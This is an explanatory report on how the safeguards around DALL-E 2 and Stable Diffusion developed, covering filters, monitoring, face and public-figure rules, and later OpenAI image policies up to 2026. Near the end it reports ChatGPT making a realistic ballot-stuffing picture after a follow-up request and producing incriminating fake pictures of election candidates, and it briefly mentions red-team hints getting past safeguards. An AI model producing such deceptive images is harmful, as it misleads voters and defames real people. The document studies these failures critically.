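A stricter option was to build a model that could not draw realistic faces. OpenAI would then not have needed to rely on users to comply with its request, and a bypassed filter would have done less damage. But illustrators and designers often need people in their pictures, and the filters for sexual content had already shown that removing one kind of image can distort others. The request was a reasonable compromise for a preview with a few hundred users, though it would have been a weak safeguard for a service open to the public.

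OpenAI also put a watermark on each picture to show that a machine had made it. Smithsonian Magazine noted that users might crop it out.

### Monitoring and closed accounts

OpenAI could still deactivate a user's account over a picture that had passed the filters. An OpenAI spokesperson told the technology site Motherboard that both people and software monitored the generated images, according to Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*. When software flagged a picture, a human reviewer decided whether it broke the policy, and OpenAI deactivated the account if it did.

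Human review protected users from losing access because of a software error. By July, the process seems to have been harsher for people who repeatedly triggered the prompt filter. Grimm read reports on Reddit suggesting that users would lose their accounts after tens of warnings in as many minutes. OpenAI also refused virtual phone numbers at registration, so a banned user could not return just by creating a new email address.

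Such a rule stops people who keep rewording a prompt until something gets through. But researchers outside the red team who tested the filters to study them also risked being banned before they found the limits.

Under the terms that Grimm reproduces, OpenAI also owned every picture, and users who broke the policy lost their right to use what they had made. Grimm doubts that this sanction had much force. A picture made by a machine has no copyright in the United States, so OpenAI could not have used the quick procedures for removing copyrighted material from websites. It would have had to find the picture and then sue for breach of contract.

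### The figures of 18 May

Six weeks after the launch, Jang published the only numbers on how the monitoring was going. Users had created more than 3 million images. The monitoring had flagged less than 0.05% of those that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. Multiplying the two gives the share of confirmed violations:

0.05% × 30% = 0.015%

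Reviewers therefore confirmed flags on fewer than 15 in every 100,000 downloaded or shared images. Jang did not publish how many images users downloaded or shared. If they had downloaded or shared all 3 million, the monitoring would have flagged fewer than 1,500, and reviewers would have confirmed at most about 450. The actual numbers must have been lower, since people discard many of the images they generate.

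Reviewers did not confirm a violation in about 70% of the flagged images. Checking these images was a manageable burden, but the figures leave out violations that neither the software nor the staff noticed. If the monitoring caught only one violation in ten, for example, the real rate would have been up to 150 in 100,000. OpenAI could have estimated the number of missed violations by having people check a random sample of unflagged images, but the May update does not mention such a check.

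The percentage does not include images that users neither downloaded nor shared. Some of those images may have broken the policy, and users could have kept copies by taking screenshots. Jang also did not report how many prompts the filters had blocked, which would have shown how often people tried to break the rules.

The rate of confirmed violations also didn't measure harm, since a cheerful picture of a ballot box could break the policy while a page of stereotyped images of lawyers did not. Even if the monitoring caught every violation, the rate can't show whether DALL-E 2 was doing more good than damage.

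Finally, these were unusually well-behaved users in a closed trial. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* pointed out that it was hard to predict what would happen when hundreds of thousands of people made tens of millions of images. By late September, users were making more than 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist*. Even if the violation rate had stayed at its May level, that could mean up to 300 confirmed violations a day.

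OpenAI's monitoring found very little abuse among the people it had chosen, which gave the company grounds for admitting more users gradually. At up to 1,000 new users a week, it could still notice a problem and stop admitting people.

### A risk that the safeguards did not cover

All these measures concerned how people used DALL-E 2 itself. In the system card, OpenAI also warned that even if the preview did no direct harm, showing what the technology could do "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". Vox quoted the passage and asked whether accelerating development in this way was a good thing when researchers did not yet know how to solve the problems in existing models.

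OpenAI was under the same pressure. Brundage told Vox that some OpenAI researchers were excited to get DALL-E 2 out because they could see others catching up. A waitlist could not reduce this risk because anyone could see the published pictures without an account. OpenAI could have reduced it only by announcing less or by waiting, and either would have brought it less attention.

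## What was released as Stable Diffusion, and how could a small company build it?

The public could use some text-to-image models before Stable Diffusion. DALL-E mini, an independent imitation of the first DALL-E later renamed Craiyon, let anyone type a prompt into a website and get small, often distorted pictures. Midjourney produced far better pictures, and anyone could join its beta from 12 July 2022. But Midjourney kept its weights private. Like OpenAI, it also blocked prompts likely to produce sexual or violent images, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*.

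Open models existed before Stable Diffusion. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever*, published within three days of the release, rated DALL-E mini as comparably open but said that only Stable Diffusion's pictures could rival OpenAI's and Google's. The Decoder thought DALL-E 2 still performed better. Even so, nobody had previously offered a model of nearly that quality as a free download.

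### Working on a compressed picture

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds three numbers for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue:

512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432

A diffusion model that works directly on pixels has to process all of these numbers every time it removes noise. According to a course on diffusion from MIT (2026), this uses a lot of memory on the graphics processor (GPU), and much of the work is redundant because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

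*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reported that training the most powerful diffusion models often took hundreds of days of GPU time. Generating 50,000 pictures took about five days on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, or nearly nine seconds per picture.

Their solution starts from the observation that most of the data in a digital picture describes details people hardly notice. They first trained an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder squeezes a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into a picture that looks almost the same. They then trained the diffusion model on latents only. With *x* for the picture, *z* for its latent, *E* for the encoder and *D* for the decoder,

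*z* = *E*(*x*) and *D*(*z*) ≈ *x*

Stable Diffusion's encoder divides each side of the picture by eight and keeps four numbers for each position in the smaller grid:

64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384

The diffusion model therefore works on 48 times fewer values. Its training is otherwise the same as for pixels. The software adds noise *ε* to the latent over *t* steps, which gives *z*ₜ, and adjusts the network to reduce the average of

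|*ε* − *ε*′(*z*ₜ, *t*, *y*)|²

where *y* is the caption and *ε*′ is the network's estimate of the noise. When the program makes a new picture, the decoder runs only once, after the last cycle of noise removal.

Rombach and colleagues tested how much to compress pictures by dividing their sides by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 and training each version for the same number of steps. With little or no compression, the model learned slowly. At a factor of 32, the encoder threw away too much, and the pictures soon stopped improving. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well. After 2 million training steps, the version with a factor of 8 had an FID (a measure of image quality where lower is better) 38 points lower than the version that worked on pixels.

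Reducing the number of values 48-fold speeds up the whole program by less than 48 times. In a test on filling in missing parts of pictures, with a factor of 4, Rombach and colleagues measured a speed-up of at least 2.7 times. Compression also loses some fine detail, which matters for tasks that need every pixel to be right, but for most illustrations the saving in computation was worth the loss.

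### Fitting the model on a home computer

A GPU needs memory for the model's weights and for the intermediate results of each cycle. Working on latents shrinks the intermediate results, but the weights of a huge network would still have taken too much memory. The first DALL-E had 12 billion weights and Parti had 20 billion. Stable Diffusion's main network has only 860 million, according to the copy of its documentation on GitLink, a software hosting site. At four bytes each, these take about 3.4 gigabytes, or half that if the program stores them less precisely.

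Stable Diffusion's text encoder is small too. It comes from CLIP, and OpenAI had already published it. Imagen's encoder is much larger, with 4.6 billion weights that would fill 9.2 gigabytes even at two bytes each.

Stability AI said in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that the model would need under 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer GPU and make a picture in a few seconds. By the public release, the company had cut the memory requirement to 6.9 gigabytes. Someone with a good gaming computer could therefore make as many pictures as they liked without paying for each one, sending their prompts to anyone, or staying connected to the internet.

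### Who did the work

Rombach, Blattmann and three colleagues developed latent diffusion at LMU Munich and Heidelberg University, with money from a German federal ministry and the German Research Foundation. They published the paper, code and trained models in December 2021. One of the models generated images from text and had 1.45 billion weights. It scored 12.63 on FID, a measure of image quality, close to the 12.24 of OpenAI's much larger GLIDE. So the basic design was public four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2.

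Two of the paper's researchers led the work on Stable Diffusion. Robin Rombach was still at LMU Munich, and Patrick Esser had moved to Runway, a company that makes AI tools for video and images. Stability AI also credited its own team, including Katherine Crowson, and two volunteer communities: LAION, which collects training data, and EleutherAI, which builds open language models.

Stability AI and Runway later described Stability AI's role differently. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Stability AI wrote that it had "collaborated with research partners" to release the model. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion page about a complaint over a later version, Runway named Esser and Rombach as the developers and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". The complaint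 gave Runway a reason to play down Stability AI's part, but the official model card also lists only Rombach and Esser as developers.

Most of the difficult research was finished before Stability AI provided the computers, so the company did not have to invent the method. It also ran the tests and organised the release.

### The training data

LAION supplied the training images. *LAION-5B* (2022) introduces its dataset, which contains 5.85 billion pairs of images and text from the web, 2.32 billion of them in English. LAION used CLIP to check that each text matched its image. Anyone could use the dataset for free, whereas Google and OpenAI had relied heavily on private collections.

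According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich group, training began with the English pairs at 256 by 256 pixels and continued with 170 million high-resolution pictures at 512 by 512. The developers then narrowed the training data to attractive pictures, keeping those that scored above 5 on a program's estimate of beauty, which was based on ratings from early testers. They also left out images that probably had a watermark. In all, version 1.4 was trained for about 1.17 million steps of 2,048 pictures each, or some 2.4 billion pictures counting repeats.

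The developers took far less care over harmful content than OpenAI had with DALL-E 2. The model card warns that the dataset contains adult material and "is not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". They also did not remove duplicates, and they noticed that the model had memorised some of the repeated images. Stability AI told the House subcommittee that "the original works are not stored in the AI model". This is true of most of the pictures, because a file of a few gigabytes cannot hold billions of them, but evidently not of those the model memorised.

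Simon Willison, a software developer who tried Stable Diffusion in its first week, was delighted by it but troubled that artists had not consented to the use of their work to train it and might lose income to it. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) compared the decision to use such a model with the decision to eat meat.

### What the training cost

CompVis put the training at 150,000 hours of A100 time, rented from Amazon's cloud service. The developers used 256 of the processors at once, so the work took a little over 24 days:

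150,000 / 256 ≈ 586 hours

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, estimated the market price of the computing time at $600,000, or $4 per A100 hour. In the newsletter *Import AI 328*, Clark (2023) cites Mostaque for a price of about $300,000. A discount might explain the difference, but many companies could have afforded either sum. Mostaque guessed that DALL-E 2 had taken about a million A100 hours, nearly seven times as many as Stable Diffusion, though as a competitor he had no access to OpenAI's records.

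These figures cover one successful training run. They leave out salaries, failed experiments, data collection, the university research behind the method and the rest of Stability AI's computers. The company had a cluster of 4,000 A100s, which would cost about $11.5 million a month at $4 an hour each. OSnews, citing *Forbes*, reported that the company was on track to spend $99 million on computing in 2023 and was falling behind on its bills.

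The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* reported that Mostaque could begin without outside investors partly because he had a private fortune. The large investors came once the model was a success. According to Fortune (2024), someone at the investment firm Coatue first wrote to Mostaque about ten days after the beta opened in early August. VentureBeat reported that Stability AI went on to raise $101 million.

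Training soon became cheaper still. The start-up Mosaic trained a comparable model for $160,000 within months, and Clark reported in May 2023 that Mosaic had cut the cost to below $50,000. A later experiment, *Stretching Each Dollar: Diffusion Training from Scratch on a Micro Budget*, produced a competitive model for $1,890. Even if Stability AI had not paid for an open model in 2022, others could soon have afforded to train one.

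### From a limited release to a public one

Stability AI first tested the model as a hosted service, where more than 10,000 people were making 1.7 million pictures a day. At that rate, they made more pictures in two days than DALL-E 2's users had made in its first six weeks. Stability AI wrote that it had learned a great deal from the test, but unlike OpenAI it gave no figures for violations.

Stability AI began by releasing the weights to researchers, who had to request them through Hugging Face. Know Your Meme's *Stable Diffusion* dates the start of this release to 10 August 2022. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers received the weights and that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures.

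The weights then leaked. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident to 17 August and records that users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, used the model before its public release to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. Mostaque called the leak "unfortunate", according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Mind Matters (2022).

The leak exposed a weakness in this kind of staged release. Stability AI had given researchers the model itself, whereas OpenAI's testers received only pictures. Once one of the thousand people with the file passed it on, postponing the next stage would have achieved little. The leak probably made little difference here, because Stability AI had already promised to release the model publicly soon.

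That release followed on 22 August, 12 days after the first researchers got access. Anyone could now download version 1.4, which had received slightly more training than the researchers' copy. PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022) reported that the company opened DreamStudio, its hosted service, to the public on the same day. The website charged about $12 for roughly 1,000 prompts and blocked requests for sexual or violent images, so Stability AI did impose content limits on the copy it controlled.

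Within a week, other people had built tools that the company had not yet finished. Willison described a web interface for home computers, a plug-in for Photoshop, and instructions for running the model on a Mac. The feature that impressed him most generates an image from a picture as well as a prompt. One user drew a few flat shapes for a desert, a dome and some buildings, and Stable Diffusion turned them into a detailed futuristic city with the same layout. Willison had never managed to control the composition so exactly with DALL-E.

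### The licence

People who downloaded the model had to accept a licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), which lets them use the model commercially, alter it and share their versions. The developers claim no rights in the pictures users make, whereas under OpenAI's July terms, OpenAI owned everything its users created. The licence makes users accountable for their pictures.

An attachment to the licence lists eleven forbidden uses. Users may not use the model to break the law, exploit or harm children, harass or defame people, or spread verifiably false information to hurt someone. They also may not use it to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics or give medical advice. Some rules, such as the ban on certain automated legal decisions, have little to do with pictures because the developers adapted the text from the licence for BLOOM, a language model.

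OpenAI's content policy also had eleven categories, but it banned whole subjects, including politics and sex. The restrictions in the Stable Diffusion licence mostly depend on the user's purpose or the harm done. A satirical picture of a president is allowed, but the same picture may break the licence if someone presents it as a real photograph to damage him. This is fairer to honest users than banning the subject, but much harder to enforce automatically.

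Anyone who passes the model on, or offers it through a website, must include the same restrictions in their own terms. This gives the rules some force against companies, which can be traced and have reputations to protect, but a person using the model at home can ignore them. The developers reserved the right to restrict the model "remotely or otherwise" if someone broke the licence, but they cannot reach a copy running on an offline computer.

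The model card adds further rules, some stricter than the licence's. It lists impersonating someone without their consent as misuse, in a section the developers took from DALL-E mini's card. It also describes the model as "intended for research purposes only", although the licence permits businesses to use it. This contradiction left users unsure which rules the developers meant and made the card less effective as a warning.

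### The safety filter

Stability AI announced in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that the software package would include a safety filter, switched on by default. The filter uses CLIP to convert each finished picture into an embedding, then compares it with the embeddings of a fixed list of unsuitable concepts. The developers set a threshold by hand for each concept, and the filter blocks any picture whose embedding comes closer than that. According to a copy of the model card on DeepInfra, a site that runs AI models for its customers, the developers kept the list hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

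The filter was built to catch "not safe for work" material, mainly nudity and sex, so it would normally let through a believable picture of a politician in an invented scene.

It also served a different purpose from OpenAI's filters. Stability AI described it as a way to remove pictures "that may not be desired by the model user", and told users that they could adjust it. Such a filter protects users from seeing a nude picture by accident, but it does very little to protect the subject of a fake nude, because the person making the picture controls the computer that runs the filter.

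### Mostaque's case for openness

Mostaque wanted the technology to reach as many people as possible, including those outside rich countries. In the launch announcement, he predicted that open models would help billions of people to be "more creative, happy and communicative". He expected everyone in countries such as India and Thailand to use the technology within ten years, most likely through Stability AI's models. OpenAI did not offer its tools everywhere, and a spokesperson told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that conditions in certain countries made doing so difficult or impossible.

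He also objected to control by a few powerful organisations. "Nobody has any voting rights except our 75 employees," he told TechCrunch, as The Decoder reported, and he said that billionaires, big funds and governments had no control over the company. The $101 million investment makes that independence less certain. Ownership affects what the company publishes next, but it hardly matters for a model that is already public, because no later owner can take the weights back.

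When critics complained that Stability AI had too few controls, Mostaque replied that "a percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity". The company made the same argument to the House subcommittee, comparing AI with paintbrushes, typewriters and Photoshop and saying that the user ultimately determines what a tool produces.

The comparison with Photoshop is only partly persuasive. Making a convincing fake in Photoshop takes skill and time, which limits how many people do it. Stable Diffusion greatly reduces both requirements, and the people shown in the fakes never chose to use the tool. Eight months before the release, Rombach and colleagues had called image generators a "double-edged sword" that made manipulated pictures easier to create, and had noted that deepfakes disproportionately affect women.

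Stability AI's *Stable Safety*, a later page of commitments, added that openness lets researchers and authorities examine how a model works. There is good evidence for this. By 30 August 2022, Willison and the writer Andy Baio had already studied 12 million of the pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and published their findings. No outsider could do the same for DALL-E 2. But Willison and Baio could do it because LAION's data was public, and a company could publish its data while keeping the weights on its own servers.

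### Version 2.0 and the users' revolt

Stability AI restricted the model itself in version 2.0, published in November 2022, three months after the original release. It used LAION's detector to remove adult content from the training data, according to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. According to a version 2 model card hosted by Microsoft, the cut-off was a "conservative" score of 0.1 for how likely a picture is to be unsafe.

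Mostaque's reason for removing NSFW images was the risk of child sexual abuse imagery. A model that has learned to draw both children and sex can combine them, and a developer cannot block the result once it has released the weights. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote to users, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Removing the images was a much stronger safeguard than the bundled filter because it changed what the model itself could produce.

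Mostaque also argued that adding material to a trained model is much easier than removing it, the same reasoning OpenAI had given for filtering DALL-E 2's data. This meant OpenAI could correct an overly strict filter later, and users of an open model could do the same. Mostaque reminded his critics that they could fine-tune the model on sexual images. The new version made abuse harder for casual users, but someone with enough skill and a collection of pictures could undo much of the change.

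Users also found it harder to get pictures of celebrities, and adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a Polish fantasy artist often named in prompts, no longer worked as before. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* claimed that Stability AI had removed famous modern artists' names from the captions. Mostaque denied removing artists on purpose, saying that the company had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with an open version trained on LAION's data, which contained far fewer celebrities and artists.

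His explanation is technically plausible, since the text encoder determines how the model represents a name. But Meyer (2022) noted in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* that Mostaque was reportedly less keen to discuss whether he wanted to avoid lawsuits, and thought it reasonable to assume that he did. Both could be true, since a company worried about lawsuits would have had little reason to restore the names.

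Many users angrily accused Stability AI of censorship, as others had accused OpenAI and Midjourney, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Within weeks, the company partly gave way. In its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it announced version 2.1 with "less restrictive dataset filtering" and promised that many of the old prompts would work again.

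Users did not have to switch to either version. They still had version 1.4 on their computers, and although the original licence asked them to make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest model, it also gave them permanent rights to the one they had.

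## In what order did OpenAI loosen its restrictions, and which did it keep?

Between May and November 2022, OpenAI removed almost every limit on who could use DALL-E 2, but it kept most of its limits on what people could make, including the bans on sexual, violent and political pictures. In June it relaxed one of its rules on faces and tightened two others on the same day. In September it reversed part of the tightening.

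### 18 May: up to 1,000 new users a week

OpenAI's first change affected only the size of the trial. From 18 May, it admitted up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist. Jang said that learning from real-world use was an important part of deploying AI responsibly. She said OpenAI had improved its text filters and its system for detecting violations, and hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safeguards.

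The new users had to follow the existing rules, including the ban on commercial use and the request not to share realistic faces. At 1,000 people a week, the trial would have gained about 9,000 users by 20 July, when OpenAI announced a far larger expansion.

### 21 June: sharing realistic faces

OpenAI next emailed its testers to say they could share realistic faces on social media if DALL-E had generated them. According to Vice, this meant the faces of people who did not exist. The forum thread *New DALL-E content sharing policy* reproduces the email, and a tester's tweet in The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) dates the change to 21 June.

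In the same notice, OpenAI announced that DALL-E would begin rejecting two things later that day: uploaded pictures that contained a realistic face, and attempts to depict any public figure. Until then, OpenAI wrote, the software had rejected only attempts to depict prominent political figures. Smithsonian Magazine had reported at the launch that users could not request any recognisable person by name, so the written rules may have been broader than the filter.

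OpenAI said it allowed people to share faces because of the two blocks. If nobody can upload a real face or request a famous one, a realistic face in a DALL-E picture probably belongs to no one, so posting it is unlikely to harm a particular person. But a fake news photograph can deceive people without showing anyone famous. The Decoder gave the example of invented children in a war zone, and thought OpenAI's rule against deception would probably forbid such a picture. That rule is harder to enforce automatically than a block on faces, because the same picture could be used without deceiving anyone, for example to illustrate a novel.

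The Decoder also mistakenly reported that OpenAI had previously blocked DALL-E 2 from generating faces at all. The request that Jang described in May covered only sharing them.

The block on uploads enforced a written rule that some testers had evidently ignored. When OpenAI lifted the block in September, it acknowledged that users missed trying out hairstyles on themselves. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* also reported that the feature had existed earlier and OpenAI had removed it for security reasons.

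OpenAI did not define "public figure" in the notice. One user on the forum asked about dead public figures, such as Napoleon and Elvis, and about King Tut and the Mona Lisa. Another said that pictures of people have many harmless uses, and that abuse depends on intent and context. A third preferred to remove the ability entirely, because if a system could depict real people for good purposes, a user might trick it into depicting them for bad ones. OpenAI's policy in 2022 was closer to the third view.

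### 20 July: a million invitations, prices and commercial rights

On 20 July OpenAI moved DALL-E 2 from a research preview into beta and began inviting one million people from the waitlist. It also began charging for use beyond a free allowance of 50 credits in the first month and 15 in each later month. One credit paid for a prompt, which returned four pictures, or for an edit or variation, which returned three. A further 115 credits cost $15, or about 3.3 cents for each picture made from a prompt.

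Users could now sell their pictures, including those made during the preview, and print them on merchandise, though OpenAI still owned the pictures. OpenAI wrote that people planned to illustrate children's books and newsletters and design game characters.

OpenAI kept its content rules, including the June blocks on real faces and public figures. It justified the expansion with what it had learned during the preview, citing more accurate filters and continued monitoring by people and software.

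Before the beta, OpenAI had also added a measure against bias. If a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", the system now produced a more varied set of people. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI did not publish the underlying percentages, but if the share of users who said so rose twelvefold, it was at most about 8% beforehand (100% divided by 12), which suggests that DALL-E 2's pictures of people had been quite uniform.

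This measure made the pictures more varied without restricting users. It did not remove the bias from the model itself, because OpenAI applied the technique at the system level, when the system received a prompt.

### 31 August: outpainting

OpenAI's next announcement added a feature, outpainting, but did not change the rules. DALL-E could already change part of a picture. Outpainting let users extend a picture beyond its original borders and make it any shape, while the model continued the existing shadows, reflections and textures. TechBriefly (2022) reproduces OpenAI's tweet about the launch, dated 31 August. OpenAI said the feature was meant to help users extend their creativity.

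Outpainting worked on uploaded pictures as well as generated ones, but the block on realistic faces still applied, so someone could extend a photograph of a landscape but not a family portrait. New users still had to join the waitlist, although it was moving much faster. Six weeks after OpenAI started sending the million invitations, it wrote that more than one million people were using DALL-E. To reach that number, it must have admitted people at more than 160 times the maximum rate it set in May.

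### 19 September: uploading real faces

On 19 September OpenAI told users by email that they could again upload and edit photographs that contained faces. Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022) reproduces the message. OpenAI wrote that users missed designing outfits for themselves and changing the backgrounds of family photos. A reconstructive surgeon had used DALL-E to help patients picture their results, and filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them.

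These uses had been just as reasonable in June, when OpenAI blocked them. OpenAI said it made the change because its safety system had improved. It said its filters had become better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content while raising fewer false alarms, and that it had developed new techniques to detect and respond to misuse.

Users still needed the rights to a photograph and the consent of the people in it before uploading it. *OpenAI Starts Letting DALL-E 2 Users Edit Faces on Synthetic Images* (2022) noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would enforce the consent rule. Software cannot tell from a photograph whether the people in it agreed to the upload.

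OpenAI therefore relied on users to be honest about consent and on filters to stop the worst results. If someone uploaded a photograph of a former partner and asked for nudity, a filter would probably block the request. It would be much less likely to block a request to place the same person in a bar they had never visited, though that picture could still damage their reputation.

The email did not mention any change to the ban on public figures. The face rules therefore developed as follows:

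| | April to 20 June | 21 June to 18 September | From 19 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing realistic invented faces | OpenAI asks users not to | Allowed | Allowed |
| Uploading photographs of real faces | A written rule forbids it, but some users do it | Software blocks it | Allowed with the subject's consent |
| Depicting public figures | Software blocks prominent politicians | Software blocks all public figures | Software blocks all public figures |

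OpenAI's rules in late September were looser on sharing and uploads than its rules in April, but stricter on celebrities. The September change came before OpenAI opened DALL-E to everyone. People still needed an invitation, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022).

### 28 September: no waitlist

Nine days later, OpenAI removed that requirement, and new users could sign up and start immediately. OpenAI wrote that it could widen access because it had improved its safety systems by learning from real-world use. It again cited better filters and new techniques for detecting misuse, in almost the same words as in the email about faces, but gave no measurement of these improvements in either announcement. The content policy still applied to everyone.

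The timeline at the end of the announcement lists five events a month too early. It puts the start of the research preview in March instead of April, and the first admissions of 1,000 people a week in April instead of May. It puts the beta in June and outpainting in July, although OpenAI's dated announcements place them on 20 July and 31 August. It also lists the first DALL-E under December 2020, although OpenAI announced it in January 2021. The consistent one-month difference suggests a clerical or technical error.

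Outpainting came nine days after the public release of Stable Diffusion's weights on 22 August, but the error in the timeline makes it appear to have come before. The beta came about a month before the release, not two months as the timeline implies.

### 3 November: the API and the growth in users

On 3 November OpenAI opened the DALL-E API to all its API customers, after testing it with several of them. Other companies could now build the model into their own products. Microsoft was adding it to a design app called Designer and to its search engine, Bing. Mixtiles, a photo company, used it to make framed artwork, and CALA used it to turn descriptions or uploaded reference images into fashion designs.

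OpenAI said it had used what it learned from serving 3 million people to build moderation into the API, including filters for hate symbols and gore, so that developers would not have to handle the hardest parts themselves. OpenAI could still filter requests that came through a developer's product, but it presumably needed the developer's help to identify and exclude a persistent abuser.

OpenAI published these figures on DALL-E's growth:

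| Date | Users | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | No figure | More than 3 million in total since launch |
| 31 August | More than 1 million | No figure |
| 28 September | More than 1.5 million | More than 2 million a day |
| 3 November | More than 3 million | More than 4 million a day |

The May total averages about 71,000 pictures a day over six weeks. By November, users were making more pictures in a day than early users had made in that whole period. The number of users doubled in the five weeks after the waitlist ended. The daily figures for both September and November come to about 1.3 pictures per user, so the growth seems to have come from new users rather than heavier use. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counted people "actively creating" pictures in September and people "already using" DALL-E in November.

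This growth also made human review harder. At the flag rate Jang reported in May, November's users could have triggered nearly 2,000 flags a day if they had downloaded or shared every picture they made. OpenAI did not publish a new rate in its announcements from June to November, so outsiders could not check how well the improved filters worked with many more users.

### The rule on public figures after 2022

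The ban on depicting public figures lasted two and a half years longer than the waitlist. OpenAI strengthened the ban for DALL-E 3, which it built into its chatbot ChatGPT in October 2023. Blocking names in prompts was not enough, because during an early trial the model had sometimes drawn public figures whom nobody had requested by name, for example in response to "a famous pop-star".

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several safeguards against depicting public figures. ChatGPT could refuse a request or remove the name before passing the request on, so that "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii". A blocklist covered particular people, and an image classifier checked the finished pictures for public figures.

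OpenAI tested the system with 500 artificial prompts that asked for public figures. One appeared in 2.5% of the early version's pictures and in none of the final version's. It then tried 500 prompts from real users that had been likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image generator refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% resulted in a public figure, and the rest produced pictures without one. The results suggest that the ban worked well against ordinary requests, although OpenAI ran the tests itself and its red team found that hints about a person's identity could sometimes get past the safeguards.

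OpenAI abandoned the general ban on 25 March 2025, when it introduced a new image generator in its model GPT-4o. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company said it would no longer block pictures of adult public figures. It would still try to block realistic pictures of famous children, as well as erotic, hateful and certain violent content. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI expected the change to help with education, history, satire and political speech. The software developer Willison called the new policy much more permissive than the one for DALL-E.

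Joanne Jang, who had announced the first widening of access in May 2022, now led OpenAI's work on model behaviour. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang (2025) described a shift from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm. She argued that OpenAI should not decide who was "important enough" for protection, and that people tend to overlook the value lost when a company forbids harmless uses. She expected some readers to see the policy as lowering safety standards, but thought that would be unfair to the team's research and debates.

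Her argument is a good reason to allow satire, which the old blanket rule had blocked. But an opt-out makes people responsible for preventing pictures of themselves. They have to know that the list exists and ask to join it, perhaps after a damaging picture has already spread.

In July 2025 OpenAI's policy still required explicit consent from any real person before a user edited a photograph of them. But a user could generate a picture of a famous person from a written prompt without consent, as long as that person had not opted out and the picture broke no other rule.

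The forum user had asked about dead public figures in 2022. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora, its video generator, after his estate complained about "disrespectful" videos. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness.

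OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) contains no separate rule on public figures. OpenAI warned that the model's greater realism could make deepfakes of real people more convincing, and wrote that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes broke its usage policies. When it tested the standard version with prompts designed to cause violations, the safeguards caught 658 of the 685 forbidden pictures the model produced (96.1%). OpenAI did not report separate results for public figures.

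On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 and advertised that it could keep people recognisable when users uploaded photographs of them. Growcoot (2026), in *I Turned Jordan Drake Into a Knight Using ChatGPT’s New Image Model*, tried it on a colleague. The first result looked little like him, but the second was unnervingly close. Four years earlier, OpenAI had blocked all uploads of faces.

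OpenAI added a narrower restriction on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections. According to Clubic's *Face aux deepfakes électoraux, OpenAI mise sur une parade inattendue*, ChatGPT would draw scenes of election interference, or pictures that might discourage voting, as illustrations instead of realistic photographs. OpenAI's head of elections, Josh Lawson, said the problem with deepfakes was deception, not social commentary. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, noted that OpenAI's original election post in May had mostly pointed to its existing policies.

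The new rule worked in some tests. *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that when asked for a realistic picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box, ChatGPT produced an illustration and kept to that style after a second request. But Clubic reported a French test in which ChatGPT first drew a cartoon of an official stuffing a ballot box, then made a realistic version when the user asked for one.

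Named candidates had less protection. NewsGuard, which checks the reliability of news and other content, asked Images 2.5 for incriminating pictures of ten Democratic and ten Republican candidates. The system produced 16 of the 20, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026). One showed a Senate candidate at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although there is no evidence that they ever met.

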